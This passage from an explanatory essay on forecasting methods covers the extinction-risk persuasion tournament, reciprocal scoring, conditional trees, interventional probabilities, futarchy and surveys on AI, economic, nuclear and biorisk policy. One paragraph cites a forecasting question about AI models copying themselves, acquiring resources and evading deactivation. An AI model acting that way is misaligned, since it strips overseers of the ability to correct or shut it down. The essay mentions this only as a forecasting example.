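| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts put the probability of a catastrophe about twice as high as the superforecasters did, and the probability of extinction caused by AI about eight times as high. The groups were closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so the dispute can't have been only about AI. It seems to have been partly about how fragile civilization is in general.

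Participants could earn money by persuading others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The two sides were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

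Some participants blamed the format. They had dozens of questions to get through and debated them in comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Another wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions.

The institute then ran a smaller project in which 22 people spent far more time on a single topic. One group was worried about AI and put the risk by 2100 at about 25%, while the skeptics put it at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. Poor engagement is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. However, the participants had unusually strong views, and people nearer the middle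 might have moved more.

The discussion did show where the two groups agreed. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Both groups also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including AI-caused extinction and cases where AI leads to the loss of half the population and a large drop in well-being. The skeptics put the chance of some such outcome at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

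Under the accumulation formula, the skeptics' 0.1% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.3% over 1,000 years at a constant yearly rate. Their 30% must therefore reflect the wider set of outcomes, an expectation that the danger will come later, or both. The worried group's 25% by 2100 would grow to about 98%, yet they said 40%, so they evidently expect the danger to fall sharply if humanity gets through this century. Karger concludes that both groups take the long-run risk seriously but disagree strongly about its timing. They would then agree on some precautions but not on how urgent those precautions are.

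### Rewarding honesty when the truth comes too late

The Brier score can reward honest forecasts only once the outcome is known. The organizers of a tournament held in 2022 can't wait until 2100 to pay forecasters, and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay about the XPT, explains that most of the tournament's prize money rewarded participants for persuading others, forecasting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, or guessing what other forecasters would say.

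Where no reliable statistics exist, LEAP plans to ask its panelists to estimate later what the true value was on the forecast date, and to score the earlier forecasts against that estimate. This should work well if people judge the present better than they predict the future. But forecasters still have to wait years for their scores, and they may start predicting the panel's biases as well as the facts.

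Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for the outcome by asking people to predict what another group of skilled forecasters is saying now. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend dividing forecasters with strong track records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of their error. Forecasters who expect the other team to research the question carefully and reach a good answer should do the same.

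Rewarding people for matching answers does not guarantee effort. Suppose three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after careful modeling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

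Karger, Monrad and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Each forecaster sees a signal s, which is the true value θ plus random error, and more effort e makes the error smaller. The forecaster chooses a forecast f to maximize

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here f̄ is the average forecast of the others, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of effort. The best forecast is a weighted average of two expectations:

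f = (α E[θ | s] + π E[f̄ | s]) / (α + π).

E[θ | s] is the forecaster's best estimate of the truth after seeing the signal s. This estimate equals s if the forecaster has no other information. If the others report their own signals, their errors cancel out in the average, so the best guess of f̄ is also s. The weighted average is then s, and the forecaster does best by reporting it honestly. A larger prize makes an accurate signal more valuable, so it also encourages effort.

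The result depends on forecasters' errors cancelling out. If everyone has read the same misleading article, they will share its error, and reciprocal scoring will reward them for repeating it. An honest forecaster who knows that the others are biased will also lose the prize to anyone who copies their bias. Karger, Monrad and colleagues answer that superforecasters have proved well calibrated on many topics, so forecasters have little reason to expect bias from them. That answer is weaker for extinction, because nobody has a track record of forecasting it.

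The method also gives people a reason to ignore information that the other team may lack. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. People may also be lazy or collude, so organizers can require visible contributions to team discussions, keep team membership anonymous, and score people against several teams instead of one.

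Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 with ten questions on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, whose answers would be known within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy. The reciprocal scoring group competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which used all the percentiles people gave, the group with accuracy prizes did slightly better than the reciprocal scoring group (−0.61 compared with −0.51), and both again did better than the control group.

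This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on short-range questions, where data are plentiful and skilled forecasters should roughly agree. On AI-caused extinction, however, the medians of two skilled groups differ by a factor of eight. If the target was the superforecasters' median, an expert who believed the probability was 3% would win more by writing 0.38%. The prize would reward predicting the superforecasters' answers, and the expert's answer would not reveal what the expert believed. Researchers can avoid this by asking separately for a person's own estimate and for a prediction of other people's.

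People who predict others' views well may also deserve more weight for their own estimates. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes measuring this skill alongside ordinary accuracy. In the XPT, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have been better judges of risk, but someone whose own opinion is close to the group's median can also predict that median without much insight, so the pattern isn't strong evidence that the lower estimates are right.

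### A share of panelists is not a probability

People can easily mistake a prediction of others' judgments for a probability. In 2025, for example, LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. In the first release of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario.

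Readers objected that a forecast that 30% of panelists will pick a scenario is not a 30% probability of that scenario. Similarly, a candidate who is expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will be slow but expects 30% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another thinks rapid progress is 30% likely and expects the whole panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to choose it otherwise. Both should answer 30%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance.

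Let p be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it if it didn't. The expected share is

s = pa + (1 − p)b, so p = (s − b) / (a − b).

An answer of 23% is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about AI:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
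|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Even this calculation assumes that panelists answered the question as written. LEAP scores such answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. But the scenario descriptions filled several pages, and many panelists may have given their own probability of rapid progress instead. At least one later said publicly that he had misunderstood the question.

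The institute corrected the report and its announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Karger defended the design, saying that researchers can score a prediction about the panel in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about which scenario came true. He also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence.

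Both points are fair, but new wording can't show which question each respondent was answering, so anyone who uses 23% as the probability of rapid progress is still guessing what respondents meant. A critic of the question proposed asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, for the share of the panel that would agree with them if that scenario came true. Researchers could then score the answers about the panel and still learn what people believe about AI.

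The "best match" wording causes a smaller problem. Panelists in 2030 will have only three scenarios to choose from, so "slow" will be the best match even if AI has improved less than the slow scenario describes. The average forecast that 28% of panelists will choose "slow" therefore doesn't show how likely people think that scenario is.

### Near-term questions that would change a long-range estimate

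Another way to deal with the long wait is to look for earlier events that would change a forecaster's estimate. A conditional tree starts with a long-range question and branches into near-term events. For each event, the forecaster estimates the probability of the long-range outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a study, run between May 2022 and October 2023, on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in population below 5,000. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each for events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly shift their estimate. They turned the responses into 75 precise questions, and eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much the answer to each would affect their own view.

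A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the estimate by a lot. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 10% and gives some warning event a 20% chance. The estimate would rise to 18% if the event happened and fall to 8% if it didn't. Weighted by probability, these must average out to the present estimate (0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 8 = 10). The average shift is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points. McCaslin and colleagues use a more elaborate measure, the value of information, which also accounts for both the size of the shift and the probability of the event.

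An alarming event can therefore make a poor question. One question in the project with 22 participants was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. According to Karger's interview, such a finding would have raised the skeptics' estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they didn't expect the answer to change their view.

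McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Their questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the best was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's rights by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It scored 3.55% of the maximum possible value, while the best of the popular questions scored 0.28%. The popular questions were not designed to do well on this measure, since such questions often concern events that are interesting in themselves.

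The comparison rests on eight people who made difficult judgments quickly, often about very small probabilities. The specialists seemed to find it more useful to ask whether AI had become very capable or whether developers had aligned it with human intentions, while the superforecasters seemed to prefer questions about concrete harm. But all the specialists were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were fairly skeptical, so the difference may reflect their views on AI rather than their training.

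Even a good near-term question may do little to settle a dispute. In the 22-person project, the best question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap between the two groups. So far, the method has been useful mainly for showing forecasters what their own long-range estimates depend on. When the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can check whether forecasters revise those estimates as much as they said they would.

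## What it means to assume a policy

A conditional tree shows how a forecaster's estimate would change after learning that some event had happened. A government choosing a policy, however, would be causing the event rather than learning about it. The word "if" can refer to either case, and the two interpretations can lead to opposite decisions.

### Adopted or imposed

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely worlds, advanced AI is dangerous in half and fairly safe in the other half. Governments adopt a safety policy in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 20% of the safe ones, since they are more likely to act where they see danger. The policy raises the chance of a good outcome in both kinds of world, from 40% to 60% in dangerous ones and from 90% to 95% in safe ones.

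| | Number of worlds | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with the policy | 400 | 240 |
| Safe, with the policy | 100 | 95 |
| Dangerous, without the policy | 100 | 40 |
| Safe, without the policy | 400 | 360 |

Of the 500 worlds with the policy, 335 (67%) turn out well, compared with 400 (80%) of the 500 without it. These conditional probabilities are correct, but they make a helpful policy look harmful because four-fifths of the worlds with the policy were dangerous to begin with.

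To find the interventional probability, suppose someone imposed the policy in all 1,000 worlds. Then 300 of the dangerous worlds and 475 of the safe ones would turn out well, or 77.5% of all the worlds. If someone blocked it everywhere, the figures would be 200 and 450, or 65%. The policy therefore raises the probability of a good outcome by 12.5 percentage points.

In symbols, with w standing for the type of world:

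P(good | policy adopted) = Σ P(w | policy adopted) × P(good | w, policy)

P(good | policy imposed) = Σ P(w) × P(good | w, policy)

The two probabilities differ only in their weights. Learning that the policy was adopted raises the weight on dangerous worlds from 50% to 80%, while imposing the policy leaves it at 50%. Statisticians often write the interventional probability as P(good | do(policy)). They would call danger a confounder here because it affects both adoption and the outcome.

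Confounding can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose governments adopted the policy in 20% of dangerous worlds and 80% of safe ones, perhaps because well-run countries pass more safety laws and also have fewer accidents. The conditional probabilities would then be 88% with the policy and 50% without it, a gap of 38 points, which is three times the real effect.

An investor who knows only that the policy has passed should put the probability of a good outcome at 67%. A minister deciding whether to pass it should compare the probability with the policy, 77.5%, to the probability without it, 65%. If the minister already knows that the world is dangerous, those figures are 60% and 40%.

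The minister also needs the right baseline. The unconditional probability of a good outcome is 73.5%, because half the worlds get the policy anyway. Imposing it everywhere would raise that by only 4 points. If a survey doesn't specify whether to compare a policy with its absence or with what governments would otherwise do, it could get either answer.

### Six economic policies

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for interventional estimates of six American policies in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so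 the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and continent.

Respondents forecast economic growth and labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They made one set of forecasts assuming that the United States adopted none of the six policies by the end of 2026, and another assuming that it adopted exactly one. They were instructed to judge each policy in isolation and to ignore the political or other conditions under which it might pass. They repeated the exercise assuming rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

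The retraining program offers displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for courses. The expanded unemployment insurance replaces 75% of a displaced worker's salary for up to 18 months. The universal basic income gives every adult citizen $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% value-added tax. The "Manhattan Project for AI" spends 0.4% of national income a year on AI research and infrastructure. The compute tax applies to heavy users of electricity for AI. The job guarantee offers any adult work at $15 an hour or more.

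Without any of these policies, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030 and participation of 61% at the start of that year. With rapid AI progress, the figures were 3% and 60%. The table gives the economists' median estimates of how many percentage points each policy would add, with the rapid-progress estimate after the slash.

| Policy | Annual growth | Participation | Economists in favor |
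|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1 | 71.8% |
| Unemployment insurance | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62.3% |
| Manhattan Project for AI | +0.3 / +0.2 | 0 / 0 | 55.8% |
| Universal basic income | 0 / 0 | −2 / −2 | 37.4% |
| Compute tax | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30.5% |
| Job guarantee | 0 / 0 | +1 / +2 | 13.7% |

The instruction to ignore the conditions of adoption matters because many respondents thought rapid AI progress would make a basic income more likely, and some called it inevitable in that case. If it passed only in worlds with rapid progress, growth would average about 3% in worlds with a basic income and 2.5% or less in the others. The policy would then seem to add half a point of growth that the median economist doesn't think it would cause.

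Support did not track the estimated effects. The job guarantee had the largest expected gain in participation and the least support. Unemployment insurance came second in support, although the median economist expected it to change neither growth nor participation.

The economists' written explanations account for much of this. Many expected guaranteed jobs to be unproductive or to draw people away from better work, in which case higher participation could leave the country poorer. Some valued unemployment insurance as a stabilizer, regardless of its effect on growth or participation. Like the indicators of AI's benefits, these two measures leave out much of what people care about. Under rapid AI progress, the median estimate from both the public and the economists was that the job guarantee would raise participation by 2 points, yet 57.1% of the public supported it. The two groups must have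 differed over whether that gain was worth having, or over effects that the survey didn't ask about.

A median of zero can also hide opposing views. Some economists thought better unemployment benefits would keep people looking for work, while others thought they would make people slower to take a job.

The effects on growth are small enough that noise could account for them. In another part of the survey, with no mention of policy, the economists' median forecast for growth with rapid progress was 3.3%. With all six policies ruled out, it was 3%. But the median economist gave none of the policies more than a 15% chance of passing in time, and expected no more than 0.2 points of growth from any of them in that scenario. Ruling them out should therefore have lowered the forecast by only about 0.05 points. The unexplained difference of about 0.25 points is nearly as large as the biggest growth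 effect in the table.

Assuming rapid AI progress also leaves out part of the Manhattan Project's intended effect. One economist expected the project to raise growth by making rapid progress more likely, but a forecaster who must assume rapid progress can't count that benefit. If the project raised the chance of rapid progress by 20 points, and rapid progress added half a point to growth, this effect alone would add 0.1 points to expected growth. That may be why the median estimate was higher without the assumption (0.3) than with it (0.2).

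### Writing the policy down

Even when forecasters have been told clearly what "if" means, they need to know which policy to assume. Suppose a survey asks for the chance that AI leaves most people better off in 2050 under "strong regulation". Ortiz answers 75% and Lund 60%. Ortiz is thinking of a treaty, in force from 2028, under which all the major powers license and inspect the largest AI projects. Lund is thinking of an American law, in force from 2035, that fines companies for failing to publish safety reports. Both would give the treaty 75% and the law 60%, so they disagree only about what "strong regulation" means. Had both answered 70%, they would have appeared to agree, even though they might have given different answers if asked about the same policy.

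A usable scenario has to specify what the policy requires, who must comply, when it starts, how long it lasts, how well governments enforce it, and which countries it covers. It also has to specify whether forecasters should predict how others will respond or assume a particular response.

Karger and colleagues described the content of the compute tax fairly completely. The tax applies to models with more than 1 billion parameters and charges $50 for each megawatt-hour of AI-related electricity that an organization uses above 100,000 a year. Data centers above one megawatt must install certified monitors. An organization whose only data center draws 100 megawatts all year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours and owe about $39 million, equal to a third of its electricity bill at the average US price.

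The description doesn't specify what other countries would do or how well the monitoring would work, so respondents made different assumptions. Some economists assumed that companies would find cheap ways to avoid the tax. Others expected them to delay data centers, shrink them or move them abroad. A forecaster who assumes easy avoidance is estimating the effects of a weaker tax than one who assumes strict enforcement.

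A policy's effect usually includes how others respond to it. If one country restricts its AI companies and a rival speeds up as a result, the estimate should include that acceleration. Researchers who tell forecasters to hold everything else constant would unintentionally exclude it. They can instead specify that the rival slows down too, but forecasters would then be estimating the joint effect of the restriction and the rival's cooperation. A government that can deliver only the restriction shouldn't expect the full effect.

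Forecasters can easily overlook how long a policy will last, because "imposed" suggests that it stays in place. A law that passes by one vote may be repealed after the next election, while the same law with broad support could last for decades. A forecaster who ignores why a law passed can't tell how long it will last unless the scenario gives an end date or rules out repeal.

The more exactly a scenario describes a law, the less likely any legislature is to pass that law, and the less the forecast applies to the one it does pass. When Karger and colleagues asked how likely each policy was, they allowed for "a similar policy", with a panel of economists judging what counted as similar. This makes the question more realistic but slightly vaguer.

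### Betting on policies

Some economists would rather have people bet on the effects of policies than answer surveys about them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests that traders put its probability at about 40%. A conditional market refunds everyone if a stated condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that decision-makers run such a market for each of their options and compare the forecasts. This idea is called futarchy when applied to government, and Hanson defends it in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* against the charge that these markets measure correlation and not causation.

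The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight has been making that criticism since 2022. That year, traders betting points instead of money on one site put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. The implied chance without one was 5.4%. These two prices can't distinguish between two explanations that Dynomight gives in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. The obvious one is that air patrols could lead to clashes and then to escalation. The other is that a declaration might reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to take other dangerous steps.

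*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, describes an invented American election in which whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power in North Korea affects both who wins and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack. The market price of a bet on an attack if a given candidate wins therefore partly reflects the chance that Kim is still in power, which has nothing to do with how the candidate would govern.

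Betting on the distant future helps with only part of the problem. If people bet on a company's share price in two years, conditional on the board firing the chief executive next month, a later fall in the price can't have caused the firing, but a hidden factor could still cause both. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by Dynomight, gives the example of a rumor that the head of Tesla's board secretly wants to ruin Elon Musk. Firing Musk would suggest that the rumor was true and that more harm to the company was coming, so traders would mark the shares down even if they thought a new chief executive would do slightly better.

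Hanson's initial answer, in *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*, was that traders know about causes and aren't naive statisticians, and that those who use the most accurate kind of probability will make money and come to dominate the market. Suppose that, in the 1,000 worlds, officials know whether their world is dangerous and traders don't. A trader who pays the interventional price of 77.5 cents for a contract on a good outcome with the policy loses 10.5 cents on average, because the contract pays out 67% of the time when governments adopt the policy. Selling the no-policy contract for 65 cents loses another 15 cents on average, because it pays out 80% of the time. Even traders who understand causation perfectly will therefore drive the prices to 67 and 80 cents, and a government that follows those prices will reject a policy that helps.

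### Deciding just after the bets

Hanson accepts that this can happen when officials know more than traders do. In *Decision Selection Bias*, another of his posts, he gives an example in which prices favor keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss, but he argues from a range of other cases that such reversals are rare. They may be rare across all decisions, but safety policies seem prone to them because governments tend to adopt such policies in response to danger.

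Hanson's preferred remedy is to make sure that officials know nothing the traders don't when they decide. Officials could publish what they know or trade on it themselves. In a dangerous world, the prices would then be 60 cents with the policy and 40 cents without it, which is the comparison the minister needs. Officials could instead commit to following the market. If no trader knew whether the world was dangerous, they would learn nothing about it from the policy's adoption, and the prices would be 77.5 cents with the policy and 65 cents without it.

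Dynomight replied with an example involving two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organizer flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but suppose everyone will learn the truth about coin B before trading ends. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. A trader who pays 90 cents for coin B therefore can't lose money. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, people bid coin B far above coin A.

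Prices were correct by the time that market closed, since everyone then knew the truth. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which each day brings a 1-in-30 chance that trading ends and an equal chance that the organizer reveals coin B's type. Before either happens, let U be the fair price of coin B. Half the time trading ends first, and the contract is worth 59 cents. The other half of the time the reveal comes first, which gives a 59% chance of $1 and a 41% chance of a refund of U. So

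U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41U), which gives U ≈ 0.74.

At 74 cents against 60, the organizer will flip the worse coin whenever trading ends before the reveal.

Hanson agrees that these prices are badly biased and blames the order of events, in which people trade, then information arrives, and then someone decides. His solution is to hold a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip coin A, flip coin B, or wait. Because no information can arrive between the trading and the flip, coin B would trade at its true value of 59 cents. If waiting were certain to reveal coin B's type to the organizer, it would be worth 84 cents (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.6), which correctly shows that waiting is best.

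This deals with the coin examples, but few policies are decided at a single, clear moment. A legislature may amend a bill for months, and a cabinet may act on intelligence that it can't publish or let its members trade on. Full disclosure would also be hard in the no-fly zone example, where the missing information was the temperament of NATO's leaders.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that bias would persist even if the market alone made the decision. Its example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in New York as a monument to prosperity. If traders believe that the market approves such waste only when the economy is strong, they will pay more for contracts that assume approval, and the higher price will bring approval about. This could happen while traders hold scattered private information about the economy. The argument is less convincing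 just before the decision, because if the final prices already reflect what traders know, approval follows mechanically from those prices and gives traders no new information.

The essay offers little evidence from practice. Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features, conditional on the company testing them. Contracts at low and middling prices were far overpriced. The essay suggests that employees saw the decision to test a feature as a sign that it had merit, which would be the predicted bias. But some features never reached customers, and Ford may have unwound those bets instead of settling them at zero, so part of the apparent error could come from the records.

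Surveys can use Hanson's idea without a market. Researchers can describe the world just before the decision, including how dangerous AI appears to be and what governments know, and then ask respondents what would happen under each choice. The description must cover everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, and leave out anything the policy would change. As the Manhattan Project question showed, fixing the pace of AI progress in advance can hide part of a policy's effect.

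### Deciding by lottery

A government can also break the link between danger and adoption by sometimes choosing at random. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and officials decide as they like, after seeing the market's prices. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin flip decides whether to adopt the policy. Since adoption is random whenever money is at stake, the prices in the 1,000-world example would be 77.5 and 65 cents.

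Someone must then be willing to choose a policy at random, which is tolerable for a training program but alarming for a no-fly zone. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proves that some randomness is unavoidable if traders are always to do best by reporting what they believe. In its example, a manager is choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%, but an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money only by correcting A's figure, and only if the manager hires A. The expert can therefore profit by pushing B's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires A, the worse developer.

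Chen and colleagues remove this temptation by giving every option some chance of selection and dividing each reward by that chance. If the manager picks an option with probability d and an accurate forecast would normally earn s, the expert receives s/d when that option is picked. The expected payment is d × s/d = s, whichever option's forecast the expert improves. But if an option has a 1% chance of selection, the reward must be 100 times the normal amount when it is picked. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes seeking a different design because this scaling can also produce large losses and because the manager must sometimes choose options that look worse.

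*Decision Selection Bias* proposes a more limited lottery, in which the government randomly rejects 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. A reader of the post asked whether the market would have to count only the random rejections. In the example of the 1,000 worlds, it would. The government accepts the policy in 400 dangerous and 100 safe worlds, so the lottery would reject it in 20 dangerous and 5 safe ones. If bets on "no policy" covered every rejection, their price would fall only from 80 to 78.6 cents, and the policy would still look harmful. If they covered only the 25 random rejections, their price would be 50 cents. Bets on the policy are priced at 67 cents, so the gain would be 17 points, which is the policy's true effect in worlds where the government wants to adopt it.

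*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* similarly criticizes deciding 5% of cases by coin flip while letting all bets stand. Adoption would fall from 80% to 78.5% in dangerous worlds and rise from 20% to 21.5% in safe worlds, so the prices would hardly change (67.5 and 79.3 cents). Governments would have to randomize slightly more than half their decisions before the policy looked even neutral.

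Letting bets stand only when the decision is made at random avoids this, but according to the essay it would let rich bidders buy decisions. Suppose bets stand 1% of the time, and otherwise officials choose the contractor with the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor who props up its own price wins the contract 79% of the time but risks its money only 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to stake nearly 160 times the value of the contract. Honest traders would have little reason to bet against it, since their money would be tied up for a 0.5% chance of profit.

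This is a serious problem for rare lotteries with ordinary stakes. Multiplying the stakes, as Chen and colleagues do, would make the manipulator's expected losses large again if someone guaranteed the payments. The essay goes further and argues that prices must revert to conditional estimates as soon as officials take them into account. That doesn't follow for traders who care only about their winnings, because their bets are void whenever officials make the choice.

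For decisions that nobody would make at random, Hanson has suggested markets whose bets count only if an election is very close, so that the winner is almost random. This removes most of the confounding, but the estimates apply only to close elections. For example, electing a candidate who would contest a narrow defeat might look safer in these markets than it would be after a landslide.

A survey doesn't need a lottery, because researchers can ask for the interventional probability directly. However, they can't reward accuracy, because nobody will see the same world both with and without the policy. They also can't be sure that respondents followed the instruction, though asking for the conditional probability as well would provide a partial check. An expert who gives 67% if governments adopt the policy and 77.5% if someone imposes it has taken account of what adoption reveals. An expert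 who gives the same figure twice may believe that adoption reveals nothing, or may not have noticed that the questions differ.

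## How far estimates move with the effort assumed

In March 2009, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel asked 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington when machines would reach four milestones, including passing for human in conversation (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). Respondents gave dates assuming ordinary funding and dates assuming the world spent $100 billion a year on the research, much as energy specialists forecast costs under different research budgets. The extra money moved their dates by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

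Many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. Several thought that so much funding would slow the field, because scholars would turn their attention to income and administration. Goertzel and colleagues think these answers were sincere, since the respondents stood to gain most from the funding. The answers are still hard to interpret, because a typo led some respondents to consider $1 billion instead of $100 billion.

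Respondents to the survey also estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if an open-source project, the US military or a for-profit company built the first human-level machine. Only four gave the same estimate for all three builders, but the other 17 disagreed on which was the most dangerous.

### Policies written down in advance

Later surveys asked about specific policies. In the nuclear survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert expected six policies together to halve the risk of a catastrophe by 2045. The median estimates for each policy alone were a 25% reduction for the crisis network, 20% each for failsafe reviews and an AI risk assessment, and 9% or 10% each for ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests, signing a treaty to stop the production of bomb material, and ending the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

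If the six policies worked independently, each would leave a fixed share of the risk in place, and the shares would multiply:

0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.91 = 0.35.

The package would then cut the risk by 65%. The median expert said 50%, presumably because the policies overlap. For example, a secure line between leaders and a review of warning systems both help against false alarms, so if one catches a false alarm, the other adds nothing. Multiplying the superforecasters' estimates for the separate policies gives a cut of 36%, but they gave 42% for the package. Medians from different questions need not multiply exactly, so that gap could easily be noise.

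Some events would change the risk by more than all six policies together. The median expert thought that serious fighting between Russia and the United States would triple the risk, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would multiply it by 2.3. Experts gave such an invasion a 25% chance by 2030. If the effects of the invasion and the policies also multiply, the risk after an invasion would be 15% above its present level even with all six policies in force (2.3 × 0.5 = 1.15).

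In its 2025 biorisk survey, the Forecasting Research Institute varied both policy and technology, asking 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to consider thirteen possible AI capabilities. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In the separate influenza scenario, experts put the risk at 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points.

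One safeguard required companies to keep their most capable models proprietary, which stops users from downloading a model and removing its protections. Experts thought the full set of safeguards would also bring the risk close to baseline if AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts to make the virus. They seem to have expected the safeguards to remove most of the risk AI added, however large it was.

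However, how much AI adds is uncertain. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about a randomized trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to building a virus. The median forecaster expected 12% of those with only internet access to complete the three main tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI models. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

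After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues did not ask about safeguards, but their findings are relevant because withholding AI's help from novices removes little risk if that help is of little use. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results are weaker evidence about the models that safeguards would have to restrain in 2028.

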